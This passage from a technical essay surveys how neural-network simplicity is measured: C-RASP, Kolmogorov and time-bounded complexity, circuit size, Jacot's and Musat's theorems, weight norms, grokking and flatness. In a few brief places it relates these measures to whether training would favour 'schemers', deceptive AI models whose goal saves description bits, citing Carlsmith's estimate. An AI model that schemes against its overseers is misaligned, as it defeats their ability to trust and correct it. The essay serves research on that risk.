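Later work has mostly moved to C-RASP, or Counting RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a program in C-RASP (with some information about positions), a transformer generalizes to longer inputs. The proof assumes an idealized learning procedure in place of SGD.

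In experiments, whether a task has a C-RASP program has been a good predictor of whether transformers generalize to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) covers regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and gives an efficient procedure for deciding which of them have a C-RASP program. Transformers generalized reliably on the tested languages that have one, but on the others their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length.

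These results concern whether a program exists, however, and a program's length is a poor guide to how much training a network needs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that there is no computable bound on how long the training strings must be before generalization to all lengths is certain. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes any sufficient length as growing faster with program size than any computable function. Computable bounds do exist for narrower classes, including transformers that store their numbers at fixed precision.

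*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a case where this may matter. Each task in the PARITY_k family has a C-RASP program, so the theory predicts success. Practice appears to contradict the prediction, which the paper suggests may be because transformers generalize only after an astronomically large sample. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a separate reason to doubt that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn. A small transformer might stumble on such a program, but the paper expects a large one with random starting weights to mix many computations chaotically.

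### Writing the language into the training objective

One could choose a language and train the network to minimise length in it, instead of guessing which language training favours. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* examines whether this is possible for transformers. It starts from two-part codes, and calls such a code universal if its hypotheses cover every computable function and the length it assigns to each function f is at most K(f) plus a constant. The invariance theorem then guarantees that the shortest total length under a universal code is within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve, whatever the data.

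No finite transformer can compute every function, so the proof uses a family of increasingly large transformers. Adding layers gives a simulated machine more time, and a longer input window gives it more memory. Most of the weights stay fixed and act as an interpreter for a universal machine, like the translator in the invariance proof. The program is stored in a row of learnable vectors placed before the input, and each bit of the program adds one bit to the code length. As the time and memory limits rise, the minimum length approaches that of a universal code, up to a constant. Such a family is called asymptotically optimal. One also provably exists for an objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle, in which the penalty is smaller for weights that cluster around a few shared values.

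A program's description length depends on where a transformer stores it. A program of n bits stored in the vectors before the input takes about n bits to describe under a suitable code. In one construction that stores the program in the network's ordinary feedforward weights, the number of weights grows with n², and standard compression methods don't easily remove the excess. Two measures of length can therefore give different lengths for the same program, even when the architecture is the same.

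The guarantees apply to the lowest possible value of the objective, and they hold up to a constant that matters less only as the data set becomes more complex. So they can't settle a comparison between two short goals any more than the original theorem could. They also don't guarantee that training reaches the minimum. To test that, the researchers trained transformers on parity and compared them with one whose weights they had set with a compiler:

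| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Error only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by compiler | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranked the solutions correctly, giving the general one a description more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find the general solution. The researchers then tried a much smaller network whose only task was to reproduce its input, and training again missed the short solution. They suggested that one cause may have been that the shared values had collapsed into a single broad cluster, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones.

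## Set limits on running time and circuit size

Kolmogorov complexity charges for a program's length but not for the time it takes to run. This Python program computes digits of pi:

```
n=10**6
a=b=2*10**n;k=1
while a:a=a*k//(2*k+1);b+=a;k+=1
```

When the loop ends, `b` holds the first million digits, apart from a few wrong ones at the end. The program has 56 characters, so K for those digits is at most about 450 bits. But each round of the loop adds a term roughly half as large as the one before, so the loop runs about 3.3 million times, on numbers up to a million digits long. This takes several trillion single-digit operations. If we change the 6 to a 9, the program stays the same length but does about a million times as much work.

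A neural network can't make up for a shorter description by running longer, because it computes its output in one forward pass, in which the input goes through each layer once. To give the millionth digit of pi, a network must either have stored that digit or compute it within the fixed number of operations in that pass. Every known method needs more operations for digits further along, so for a distant enough digit the network can't run the short program in one pass. A low K therefore doesn't show that a network of a given size can compute the function.

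### What one forward pass can compute

In each layer of a transformer, attention compares every position in the input with every other. The number of layers is fixed, so doubling the length of the input multiplies the total work by at most about four. If the number of steps a task needs grows faster than that, a given transformer will fail on long enough inputs, whatever its weights are. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) makes the general point that networks usually have bounded depth or memory, so they are not universal machines. This limit applies to a network of fixed size. A large enough network can store the answers for any finite list of inputs.

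Running the layers repeatedly removes the limit. One way is to loop them, as in the experiments that improved length generalization on parity and addition. Another is to let a language model write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought or scratchpad, before it answers. The model runs all its layers again for each new piece of text, and each run can use everything written so far. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 pieces runs 100,000 layers in total. Musat cites proofs that either method makes a transformer universal if its context, the text it can read back, is large enough. For intermediate text, this holds even when the weights have constant precision.

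So the same weights face different limits depending on how people run the model. If a claim concerns an answer the model gives at once, the relevant programs are those that fit into one pass. If it concerns an agent that writes pages of reasoning first, much slower programs count too, and K becomes more relevant. (For looped networks, Musat proves a direct link between K and the smallest weight norm.)

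### Charging for time

One could set a deadline. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object within t steps. No known program can compute a million digits of pi within ten million steps, so the shortest one we could write to meet that deadline would have to store nearly all of the digits, which takes about 3.3 million bits.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts this with a measure that weighs length and time together. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, developed it in the early 1970s, though according to the computer scientist Allender no published article defined it formally until 1984. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the definition as

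Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log t⌉ : program p outputs x in at most t steps },

where |p| is the length of p in bits and the logarithm is to base 2.

The logarithm makes sense if we think of searching for the program. Running every program of up to ℓ bits for t steps each takes about 2^ℓ × t steps, and the logarithm of that is ℓ + log t. Adding a bit of length or doubling the running time doubles the number of search steps, so each adds one bit to Kt.

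Counting running time also makes Kt computable. A program that just prints x gives an upper limit on Kt(x). Programs that are longer than this limit, or whose log running time exceeds it, can't give a lower value, so only a finite number of programs need to be run, each for a finite time. K has no such limit on running time, because a short program that hasn't stopped yet may still print x later.

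*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates Kt with a very short program that runs for a million years before it answers. But Kt adds the logarithm of running time, so on a machine that does a billion steps a second, a million years adds only 75 bits, or about nine characters of code. The pi program's trillions of operations add about 43 bits, so the million digits still have a Kt below 500 bits. K and Kt belong to a continuum of measures that add length and log running time in different proportions, so one can give time more weight, and the paper's framework can also count memory. But with any fixed weights, a short enough program can run for a long time and still count as simple, whereas a forward pass has to finish within a time limit.

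Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies a similar charge to probabilities. Schmidhuber starts in *The New AI* from a postulate about how likely slow objects are: all the objects that no method can compute within time t have, together, a prior probability at most inversely proportional to t. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives the formula

S(x) = Σᵢ Σ 2^−(i+|p|),

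where the inner sum covers the programs p that output x in 2^(i−|p|) steps. If we write t for that number of steps, then i = |p| + log t, and each program contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t. Doubling the running time halves a program's contribution.

The speed prior is a coherent way to prefer fast explanations, but using it takes a lot of computation. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that it predicts any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length). They also proved that no algorithm can compute the speed prior itself in polynomial time. Their own variant can also handle sequences with randomness, but it can't be computed in polynomial time either.

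### Counting gates

Circuit size is closer to what a network does. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, in which each gate works once per input. It has no loops, so a program that repeats a loop a thousand times becomes a circuit with a thousand copies of the loop's contents. The number of gates therefore reflects both the size of the description and the amount of computation. Santhanam (2026) points out that this also gives a complexity measure for strings, because we can read a string as the truth table of a function and take the size of that function's smallest circuit.

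The natural gate for seven-bit parity is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Six XOR gates are enough, since the first combines two bits and each later gate combines the previous result with the next bit. If XOR isn't available, each one can be built from two ANDs, one OR and some NOTs, which makes 18 gates if NOTs aren't counted. The count depends on the available gates, as description length depends on the programming language, but the choice of gates changes the count by at most a constant factor.

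These are rough figures for parity and for the digits of pi, where the circuit for pi takes a position as its input and returns the digit there:

| Measure | Parity of seven bits | First million digits of pi |
|---|---|---|
| K | 64 bits | At most 450 bits |
| Kt | 70 bits | Under 500 bits |
| K^t, ten million steps | 64 bits | 3.3 million bits, with known methods |
| Circuit size | 6 XOR gates | A few million gates at most |

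The last entry is for a stored table, because unrolling the loop would take trillions of gates. More generally, the smallest circuit is a good substitute for the shortest program except on tasks whose running time is much larger than their description length (Jacot, 2026, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*).

Circuit size is computable, but finding the smallest circuit is hard. Trying all candidates takes exponential time, and Santhanam notes that no polynomial-time method exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. In 2022 Hirahara showed that the problem is NP-complete when some rows of the truth table may take any value, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. Learning poses the same kind of problem, because the training set fixes some rows and leaves the rest open. If training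 reliably found the smallest circuit for any data, it would be solving a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution. So a claim that training favours small circuits has to be about approximations or special kinds of data.

### Parity as an OR of ANDs

Restricting a circuit's depth can also make it bigger. Suppose we allow only one layer of ANDs, each combining any number of inputs or their negations, followed by a single OR. Every function of seven bits can be written this way, in what is called disjunctive normal form. For parity, each AND must include all seven bits. If it left one out, it would accept two inputs that differ only in that bit, and one of them would have an even number of 1s. So each AND accepts a single input, and the formula needs one AND for each of the 64 inputs with an odd number of 1s. Each AND has seven literals, so the formula's length is 448.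 The formula amounts to a list of the inputs whose answer is 1, so a network built on it looks up the answer in a table.

For one class of network, this length equals a weight norm. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) introduced two-layer networks that correspond one-to-one with such formulas, and Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the construction. Each first-layer unit computes one AND. Its weight on an input bit is 1 if the AND includes the bit, −1 if it includes the bit's negation, and 0 if it leaves the bit out. The unit's threshold depends on these weights, and the unit outputs 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes the OR and can flip the final answer. Squaring a weight of 1 or −1 gives 1, so the sum of the squared first-layer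 weights is the number of literals. The smallest such sum among networks that compute a function f is therefore the length of f's shortest formula.

This equality is exact because Mingard designed the networks so that each non-zero weight is one literal. What training does with them is an empirical question. The weights can't change in small steps, so SGD isn't available. Mingard used a procedure that proposes random changes, accepts those that reduce the error, and sometimes accepts others. In some runs it also charged for the weight norm. With that penalty, it recovered the exact eight-AND formula for the parity of four of the seven bits. Without it, the network learned a sparse first layer but not the exact formula. (For the parity of all seven bits, neither version did better than chance on held-out inputs.)

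Seven-bit parity takes eight characters of Python and six XOR gates, but it has the longest formula of any seven-bit function when written as an OR of ANDs. A table fixed by coin tosses will almost always have a higher K but a shorter formula, because some neighbouring inputs share an answer and one AND can cover both.

The restriction on the weights matters more here than the number of layers. An ordinary two-layer network can compute seven-bit parity with seven hidden units. Each unit adds up all the inputs, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The thresholds run from 0 to 6. Second-layer weights of 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2 then combine the outputs to give 0 for even sums and 1 for odd ones. This network uses 49 first-layer weights of 1 instead of the formula's 448, but Mingard's class excludes it because networks in that class must have second-layer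 weights of equal size and can't have freely chosen thresholds. A result that ties weight norm to formula length in one class of network needs a new proof before it can be applied to another.

### Jacot's theorem

Jacot's theorem, released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, is about residual networks, a much more realistic class. Each layer of a residual network adds its output to a running list of numbers, as in a transformer. The theorem relates a norm on the parameters to the size of a circuit, and the argument has four parts.

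**Circuit size with a permitted error.** A circuit works on bits, so it can't compute a real-valued function f exactly. Jacot writes C(f, ε) for the size of the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that comes within an average error of ε. He then asks how fast this size grows as ε shrinks, and sorts functions by a rate γ:

C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ).

When γ = 3, halving the error multiplies the number of gates by eight. The smallest c that satisfies the inequality measures how complex f is at that rate, and its γ-th root serves as a norm.

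**Convexity above γ = 2.** A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. Functions with small circuits don't usually form a convex set, because adding many of them seems to require a circuit for each. But one can estimate a large sum by sampling its terms at random, using about ε^(−2) samples for an error of ε. Jacot samples many small, crude circuits and only a few accurate ones, which supply small corrections. When γ is greater than 2, the few accurate circuits account for most of the total size. The norm of the sum is then at most a constant times the sum of the separate norms, however many functions there are. Jacot calls this the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, and estimates from published error rates that language models are far inside it, with γ around 18. Convexity helps optimisation because it rules out solutions that are better than their neighbours but far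 from the best overall.

**A weighted norm on the parameters.** The norm multiplies the size of each parameter by how much that parameter affects the output, and adds up the results. In a simplified version,

R(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖.

A large weight that barely affects the output adds little to R, whereas it would add a lot to an ordinary weight norm. R is defined this way to measure how far a network can be pruned. If we delete connections at random and enlarge the surviving ones to compensate, about R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error near ε. A network with a small R can therefore shrink to a small circuit, however many parameters it started with. This simplified version of R relies on an approximation, so the proof uses a more complicated one that bounds how strongly the later layers can amplify a change.

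**The two-sided bound.** Jacot proves that, for any ω greater than 1,

circuit norm at rate 2ω ≲ network norm at ω ≲ circuit norm at rate ω,

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant". Very small corrections to the rates and a term for smoothness are left out here. The network norm at ω is small if the R needed for error ε is small and grows no faster than ε^(−(ω−1)).

The right-hand inequality comes from turning circuits into networks by replacing AND with a minimum, OR with a maximum and NOT with a change of sign. The left-hand one comes from pruning. If R grows like ε^(−(ω−1)), then R²/ε² grows like ε^(−2ω).

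These rates also show how loose the bound is. Turning a circuit of about ε^(−ω) gates into a network, then pruning the network back into a circuit, can produce about ε^(−2ω) gates, the square of the original number. Minimising R therefore guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could have about a million. Jacot suggests that the worst case may arise only when the intermediate steps of the best circuit are highly irregular, and shows that the gap is much smaller for functions built up from smooth pieces.

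Because of the smoothness term, the network norm penalises abrupt changes as well as circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is penalised for the jump, even though it needs very few gates. The essay that argued against expecting schemers relied on a preference for smooth functions, and this theorem offers some support for that preference in networks with a small R. It offers little help in comparing two particular short algorithms, because the bound holds only up to constants that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

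The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds a network with a small R. Ordinary training doesn't minimise R, and R is not generally convex in the parameters, which are what training changes, although the corresponding norm on functions is close to convex. Jacot calls the result a first step and expects the main difficulty to be proving that gradient descent escapes saddle points, where the error is flat but not at a minimum. His early calculations suggest that each escape roughly corresponds to learning one more sub-circuit. For circuits that feed into one another, he cites results in which learning seems to need intermediate steps that correlate with the final answer. The chain of XOR gates for parity has no such steps. Over all 128 inputs, for example, the parity of the first six bits agrees with the parity of all seven exactly half the time.

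## Measure the weight norm

A weight norm is a single number for how large a network's parameters are, most often the sum of their squares. Weight decay, a routine part of neural network training, pushes this number down. It replaces the training error with

error + λ · Σ wᵢ²,

where the wᵢ are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, every training step also shrinks each weight by a small fraction, so a weight stays large only if shrinking it would raise the error.

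Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* that weight decay in a linear network leads to the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, which removes components the examples don't need. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example in which the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ has to learn to add three numbers from the single case 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this case. The weights (3, 0, 0) have a sum of squares of 9 and get almost every other sum wrong, while (1, 1, 1) have the smallest possible sum of squares, 3, and get every sum right.

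The example depends on a lucky training case. If the case were 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 instead, the weights with the smallest norm would be (1, 1, 0), which ignore the third number. Preferring a small norm helps only when the rule people want has one.

### From the number of weights to their size

Capacity is the variety of patterns that a learner can fit. A learner with less capacity needs fewer examples before its training error becomes a good guide to its error on new examples. Theorists at first measured capacity by counting weights. According to *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, from the late 1980s, a network needs roughly as many examples as its number of weights divided by the permitted error rate, so a network with 10,000 weights and a permitted error rate of 10 percent would need about 100,000 examples.

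Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gave a bound without the number of weights in it. Suppose the magnitudes of the weights at each unit add up to at most A. Then the gap between the network's error rate and an estimate based on its training error shrinks at the rate

(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) · √(log n / m),

apart from logarithmic factors, where l is the number of layers, n the number of inputs, m the number of examples and c a constant. A network can be as wide as one likes if A stays small. But the bound is very sensitive to A. With two layers the exponent is 3, so doubling A multiplies the bound by 8, and it takes 64 times as many examples to make up for that. With ten layers the exponent is 55.

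Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, found that a penalty on the sum of |w|^p over all weights can limit capacity regardless of network size only if p is at most 2. Suppose a two-layer network has a hidden unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and we replace it with m copies, dividing each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by √m. The function stays the same, but the unit's share of the sum is multiplied by m^(1−p/2). For p = 4 and 100 copies the factor is 1/100, so a wide enough network can compute the same function with a penalty close to zero. For p = 2 the factor is 1, so adding copies doesn't lower the penalty.

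The size of the weights also has to be compared with the size of the outputs. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that shrinking all the weights by the same factor shrinks the outputs but leaves every classification unchanged, so a network can have the same error rate at any norm, however small. Dividing by the margin γ, the amount by which the right answer's output exceeds the others, corrects for this. One such measure is proportional to (1/γ²) · Π 4‖Wᵢ‖², where ‖Wᵢ‖² is the sum of squares in layer i. Halving every weight in a two-layer network of the kind just described, without thresholds, cuts the margin to a quarter, so 1/γ² rises sixteenfold. The product of the two sums of squares falls sixteenfold, so the measure stays the same.

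Bounds of this kind are better at ranking networks than at guaranteeing their accuracy. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) compared a bound that depends mostly on weight norms with one that depends more on the number of parameters. The parameter-based bound was tighter, but the norm-based bound followed the observed gaps between training and test performance more closely.

### The norm in grokking

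Some networks get all their training examples right early on, do badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly improve on them. Researchers call this grokking. The standard example is a small transformer that learned modular addition.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally strong outputs with a smaller weight norm, but the network learns it more slowly. A simulation with one adjustable weight for each circuit reproduced the delay in the fall of the test error under these conditions. The test error never fell when the generalising circuit was made less efficient, and it fell at once when both circuits were learned equally fast.

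Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, also explain the timing mathematically, in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay. Training first behaves as if there were no decay and settles where the error no longer falls. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift slowly among such solutions towards smaller norms. With λ = 0.001, the drift matters after roughly 1,000 units of time, and with λ = 0.0001, after roughly 10,000. *The Geometry of Grokking* makes the related claim that the drift reduces the norm as steeply as possible while keeping the training error at zero. In the three-weight example, every run first reached the plane of weights that sum to 3 and then moved straight to (1, 1, 1).

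*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm rose throughout training, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking. But this doesn't show that generalising solutions need larger norms than memorising ones. A network can keep lowering the usual classification loss by scaling up its outputs, so its norm may grow whichever solution it has found.

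*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) still attributes the late phase entirely to biases of the training method, and proves for several popular ones, under standard assumptions, that each step obeys

‖W‖² after ≤ (1 − λ) · ‖W‖² before + ρ,

where ρ is a bounded contribution from the error. If ρ never exceeds some limit, ‖W‖² ends up no higher than about that limit divided by λ. This caps the norm but doesn't tell us that training finds the smallest one.

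### Musat's theorem

People have long treated weight decay as a crude form of description length. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple*, noted that if we round the weights and code them with a fixed bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits is a constant plus a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This is the length of one code for one setting of the weights, whereas Musat's theorem is about the shortest program for the function.

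The networks are looped transformers that run until a halt signal fires and can write into a context that gets longer with each pass. The weights have fixed precision, so no non-zero weight is smaller in size than some δ. Let N(f) be the smallest value of Σ|w|^p, for a chosen p of at least 1, among all such networks that compute f. The revised version of the paper proves that

N(f) ≈ δ^p · K(f) / log₂ K(f),

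where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The proof goes in both directions.

**From a program to a network.** Take the shortest program for f, with n bits.

1. Encode the bits as a grid of b by b cells in which only k cells hold a 1. A fixed rule numbers all such grids, so the choice of grid identifies the program.
2. Store the grid as a matrix of weights, with δ for each 1 and 0 elsewhere.
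3. Add a small "reader" that scans the grid, one cell per pass, and writes what it finds into the context after the input.
4. Add a fixed interpreter that decodes the program and runs it on the input. It simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on a tape one cell at a time. Attention fetches the neighbouring cells, and each pass carries out one step.

The grid adds δ^p · k to the norm, the reader adds an amount that grows with b, and the interpreter adds a constant. For large n, we can choose b so that the position of each 1 encodes nearly log₂ n bits while the reader's contribution stays negligible. Then k is about n / log₂ n.

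Suppose a network with W non-zero weights computes f. Each weight joins two units, so the weights involve at most 2W units, and we can describe the connections by choosing W cells in a 2W by 2W grid. For large W this takes about W · log₂ W bits, plus a few bits per weight for the values. This description and a fixed program that rebuilds and runs the network together form a program for f. So K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, is at most about W · log₂ W, and W is at least about K(f) / log₂ K(f). Each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, so the norm is at least about δ^p · K(f) / log₂ K(f).

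The logarithm appears because a weight carries information through its position as well as its value. A one-to-one matching of 1,000 rows to 1,000 columns takes about 8,530 bits to specify, but a matrix can store it with 1,000 nonzero weights, each equal to 1.

Let K be one million bits. Its base-2 logarithm is 19.93, so the leading term is 1,000,000 / 19.93, or about 50,000 non-zero weights at about 20 bits each. The norm also depends on the precision δ. With δ = 1/8, 50,000 weights of size 1/8 have a sum of squares of about 780.

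The leading term is not yet accurate at a million bits. Distinguishing 2^1,000,000 programs in a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells takes about 86,000 ones, and the reader adds to that. A larger grid needs fewer ones but a bigger reader. The network would also need 100 million passes to load its program before it started on the input.

Since the norm grows like K / log K, a fixed penalty on it penalises long programs less than a penalty on K would. Musat proves that making λ grow with the logarithm of the best total code length corrects for this. For a million bits and δ = 1, λ is about 20. The network that minimises error plus penalty then gives a two-part code that is, in the limit, as short as the best possible. It may still compute a different function from the one with the shortest code.

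### The limits of the theorem

Musat's minimum is taken over looped transformers of every size and all their weights. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent gets near this minimum, and no one expects training to produce the network it uses, which stores a program in one matrix and has an interpreter around it.

The loop is also essential, because K does not depend on running time. For ordinary residual networks, Jacot's weighted norm, which tracks circuit size, is a better measure of simplicity.

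The theorem fails without fixed precision. A fraction between 0 and 1 can have as many digits as we like, so one small weight could store any amount of data. Computers do store weights at fixed precision, which makes this condition easier to accept than the loop.

The theorem is also too coarse for short programs. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal would save at most 50 bits. Near a million bits, a difference of that size changes the leading term by only two or three weights, while the error in the construction above is tens of thousands of weights.

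A May 2026 version of the paper claimed less about the norm and more about probabilities. Its theorem covered networks that print a single string and did not specify the constants. For a million bits, its two bounds allow anything from roughly 23,000 to a million non-zero weights.

It also claimed that weight decay amounts to a prior matching Solomonoff's, which gives each program of ℓ bits a probability of about 2^−ℓ. The bounds it gave were very wide. If we ignore the unknown constants, an output with a K of one million could have a probability anywhere between 2^−1,000,000 and 2^−50,000. The argument for the upper bound also fails. It gives each network with W non-zero weights a probability of 2^−W and sums over W as though the terms shrank as W grew. But the number of such networks grows faster than 2^W, so the terms grow.

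The revised version has partial results in the opposite direction. Suppose we draw d weights independently from the same distribution and let d grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance that the norm stays below any fixed value goes to zero, and so does the prior probability of the small networks that encode short programs. If the expected number converges to some μ, the network almost certainly does nothing when d is large. To print or halt, it needs a coordinate with a non-zero weight going in and a non-zero weight reading it out, and the chance of that is at most about 2μ²/d. For μ = 100 and a million weights, this bound is 2 percent. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, gives every program a fixed positive probability. The partial results might not hold for a prior in which the weights depend on one another.

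### When norm and description length disagree

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of penalty in recurrent networks that predict the next symbol of a string. The strings come from six artificial languages, such as equal numbers of a's and b's, correctly nested brackets, and a fragment of English with one noun. For each language, the researchers started from a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities matched the true ones, built by hand or found by an earlier search, and tested whether each objective would keep it.

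The description length included the network's structure and its weights, written as fractions. In this code, 0.1 is shorter than 0.02234, because 0.1 is 1/10 and 0.02234 is 1117/50,000. But 0.1 adds about 20 times as much to the sum of squares.

Description length jumps when a weight changes slightly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) plotted description length around a correct network and found a highly irregular surface, while the norm penalties gave smooth ones. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better. In the version shown here, it could change only the weights. The last two columns show how much each network's test error exceeds the lowest possible.

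| Language | Bits, MDL penalty | Bits, norm penalty | Sum of squares, MDL penalty | Sum of squares, norm penalty | Excess, MDL penalty | Excess, norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 139 | 268 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 239 | 445 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 408 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 490 | 1,426 | 32.1 | 29.4 | 0.0% | 11.2% |
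| Nested additions | 635 | 1,553 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Toy English | 552 | 1,704 | 51.0 | 19.6 | 0.8% | 39.3% |

For all six languages, the network chosen by the norm penalty had a smaller norm but a longer description than the MDL network. It also fitted the training strings better, so the MDL network would score worse on the norm objective at any value of λ. A larger λ might still have led the search to a third network that generalises well. On the two simplest languages, choosing the norm-penalised network did not hurt generalisation. On the other four, the norm-penalised networks had fitted accidental patterns in the training sample.

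The results were less clear when the algorithm could also add and remove units. For both bracket languages, the MDL network had a shorter description and a smaller norm than the norm-penalised network, whose larger norm allowed a closer fit to the training strings.

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent starting from the golden networks for three of the languages. With a norm penalty, the sum of squared weights fell by 1 to 4 percent, while the number of bits needed to encode the weights rose 20- to 33-fold. For the language with a single kind of bracket, for example, the sum fell from 104.6 to 100.9 and the bits rose from 148 to 4,874. Test error went up slightly in every case. We can learn little about the norm penalty from the rise in bits, because the rise was about as large without the penalty. Gradient descent moves every weight off its simple fraction, and the code then uses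 bits to encode digits that may hardly affect the output.

These results don't contradict Musat's theorem, which holds only when the weights have limited precision. Here the weights could be arbitrarily precise. The networks were also tiny, and Abudy and colleagues haven't tested the approach on transformers. But the experiments show that penalizing the norm can lead a search away from a short, correct solution it already has, even when the architecture is fixed.

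### Comparing two solutions by norm

The norms of two solutions to a task can be compared only if the networks share an architecture, including the precision of their weights, because the smallest norm for the same function can differ between architectures, as it did for seven-bit parity.

The networks being compared also need the same training loss, the quantity that training lowers. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because two networks can both classify every example correctly while one is far more confident, and greater confidence takes larger weights. If the losses differ, one can train the network with the higher loss further, or plot norm against loss for both and compare the norms where the losses match.

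Finally, the figure for each solution should be the smallest norm anyone can reach with it. The norm at the end of an ordinary run depends partly on the starting weights, how long the decay has had to work, and how weight size is spread across layers, which can vary without changing the function. So it is better to continue training both networks under the same weak decay until the norm levels off, and to repeat this from several starting points. Held-out inputs can be used to check that each network still gives the answers that define its solution. The lowest norm found is only an upper limit on the true minimum, because a better search might find a lower one. If repeated runs of one solution end between 95 and 120, a rival at 100 is not measurably simpler or more complex.

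## Measure flatness and check it against rescaling

Flatness, unlike a weight norm, measures how precisely the parameters must be set. A trained solution is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise the error, and sharp if they raise it steeply.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, explained why a flat solution should count as simple. They drew the largest box they could around the trained weights while keeping the outputs nearly the same everywhere inside it. Suppose a weight lies between −8 and 8, and the box lets it be off by up to 1 either way. A sender can describe the weight by halving the range repeatedly, each time writing 0 or 1 to show which half contains it. After four halvings the range is 1 wide and fits inside the box, so four bits are enough. If the weight may be off by only 1/1024, the message takes 14 bits. For the whole network, the message length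 is a constant minus Σ log₂ Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the tolerance for weight i, so a bigger box means a shorter message.

They then trained networks to enlarge the box as well as to lower the error. On a noisy classification task where no method can get below 9.27 percent error, ten networks trained this way ended at most 0.25 percentage points above that limit. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 points above it. The search for flat solutions left a single working hidden unit with a weight of 30 or −30. Weight decay penalises weights that large, so preferring flatness and preferring a small norm can lead to different solutions.

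Later work mostly measures sharpness by second derivatives. Let L be the training error and h its second derivative with respect to one weight. At a minimum, moving that weight by Δ raises L by about ½hΔ². If we tolerate a rise of ε, the weight may be off by √(2ε/h), so making h four times larger halves the tolerance and adds one bit to the message. For many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H, and there are two common ways to reduce it to one number:

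- The trace, tr H, is the sum of the second derivatives for the individual weights. Random changes with variance ρ² in every weight raise the error by about (ρ²/2) · tr H on average.
- The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The worst change of length ρ raises the error by about (ρ²/2) · λ_max.

Neither is a number of bits. The message length adds up logarithms of curvatures, whereas the trace adds up the curvatures themselves.

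### Two settings of two weights

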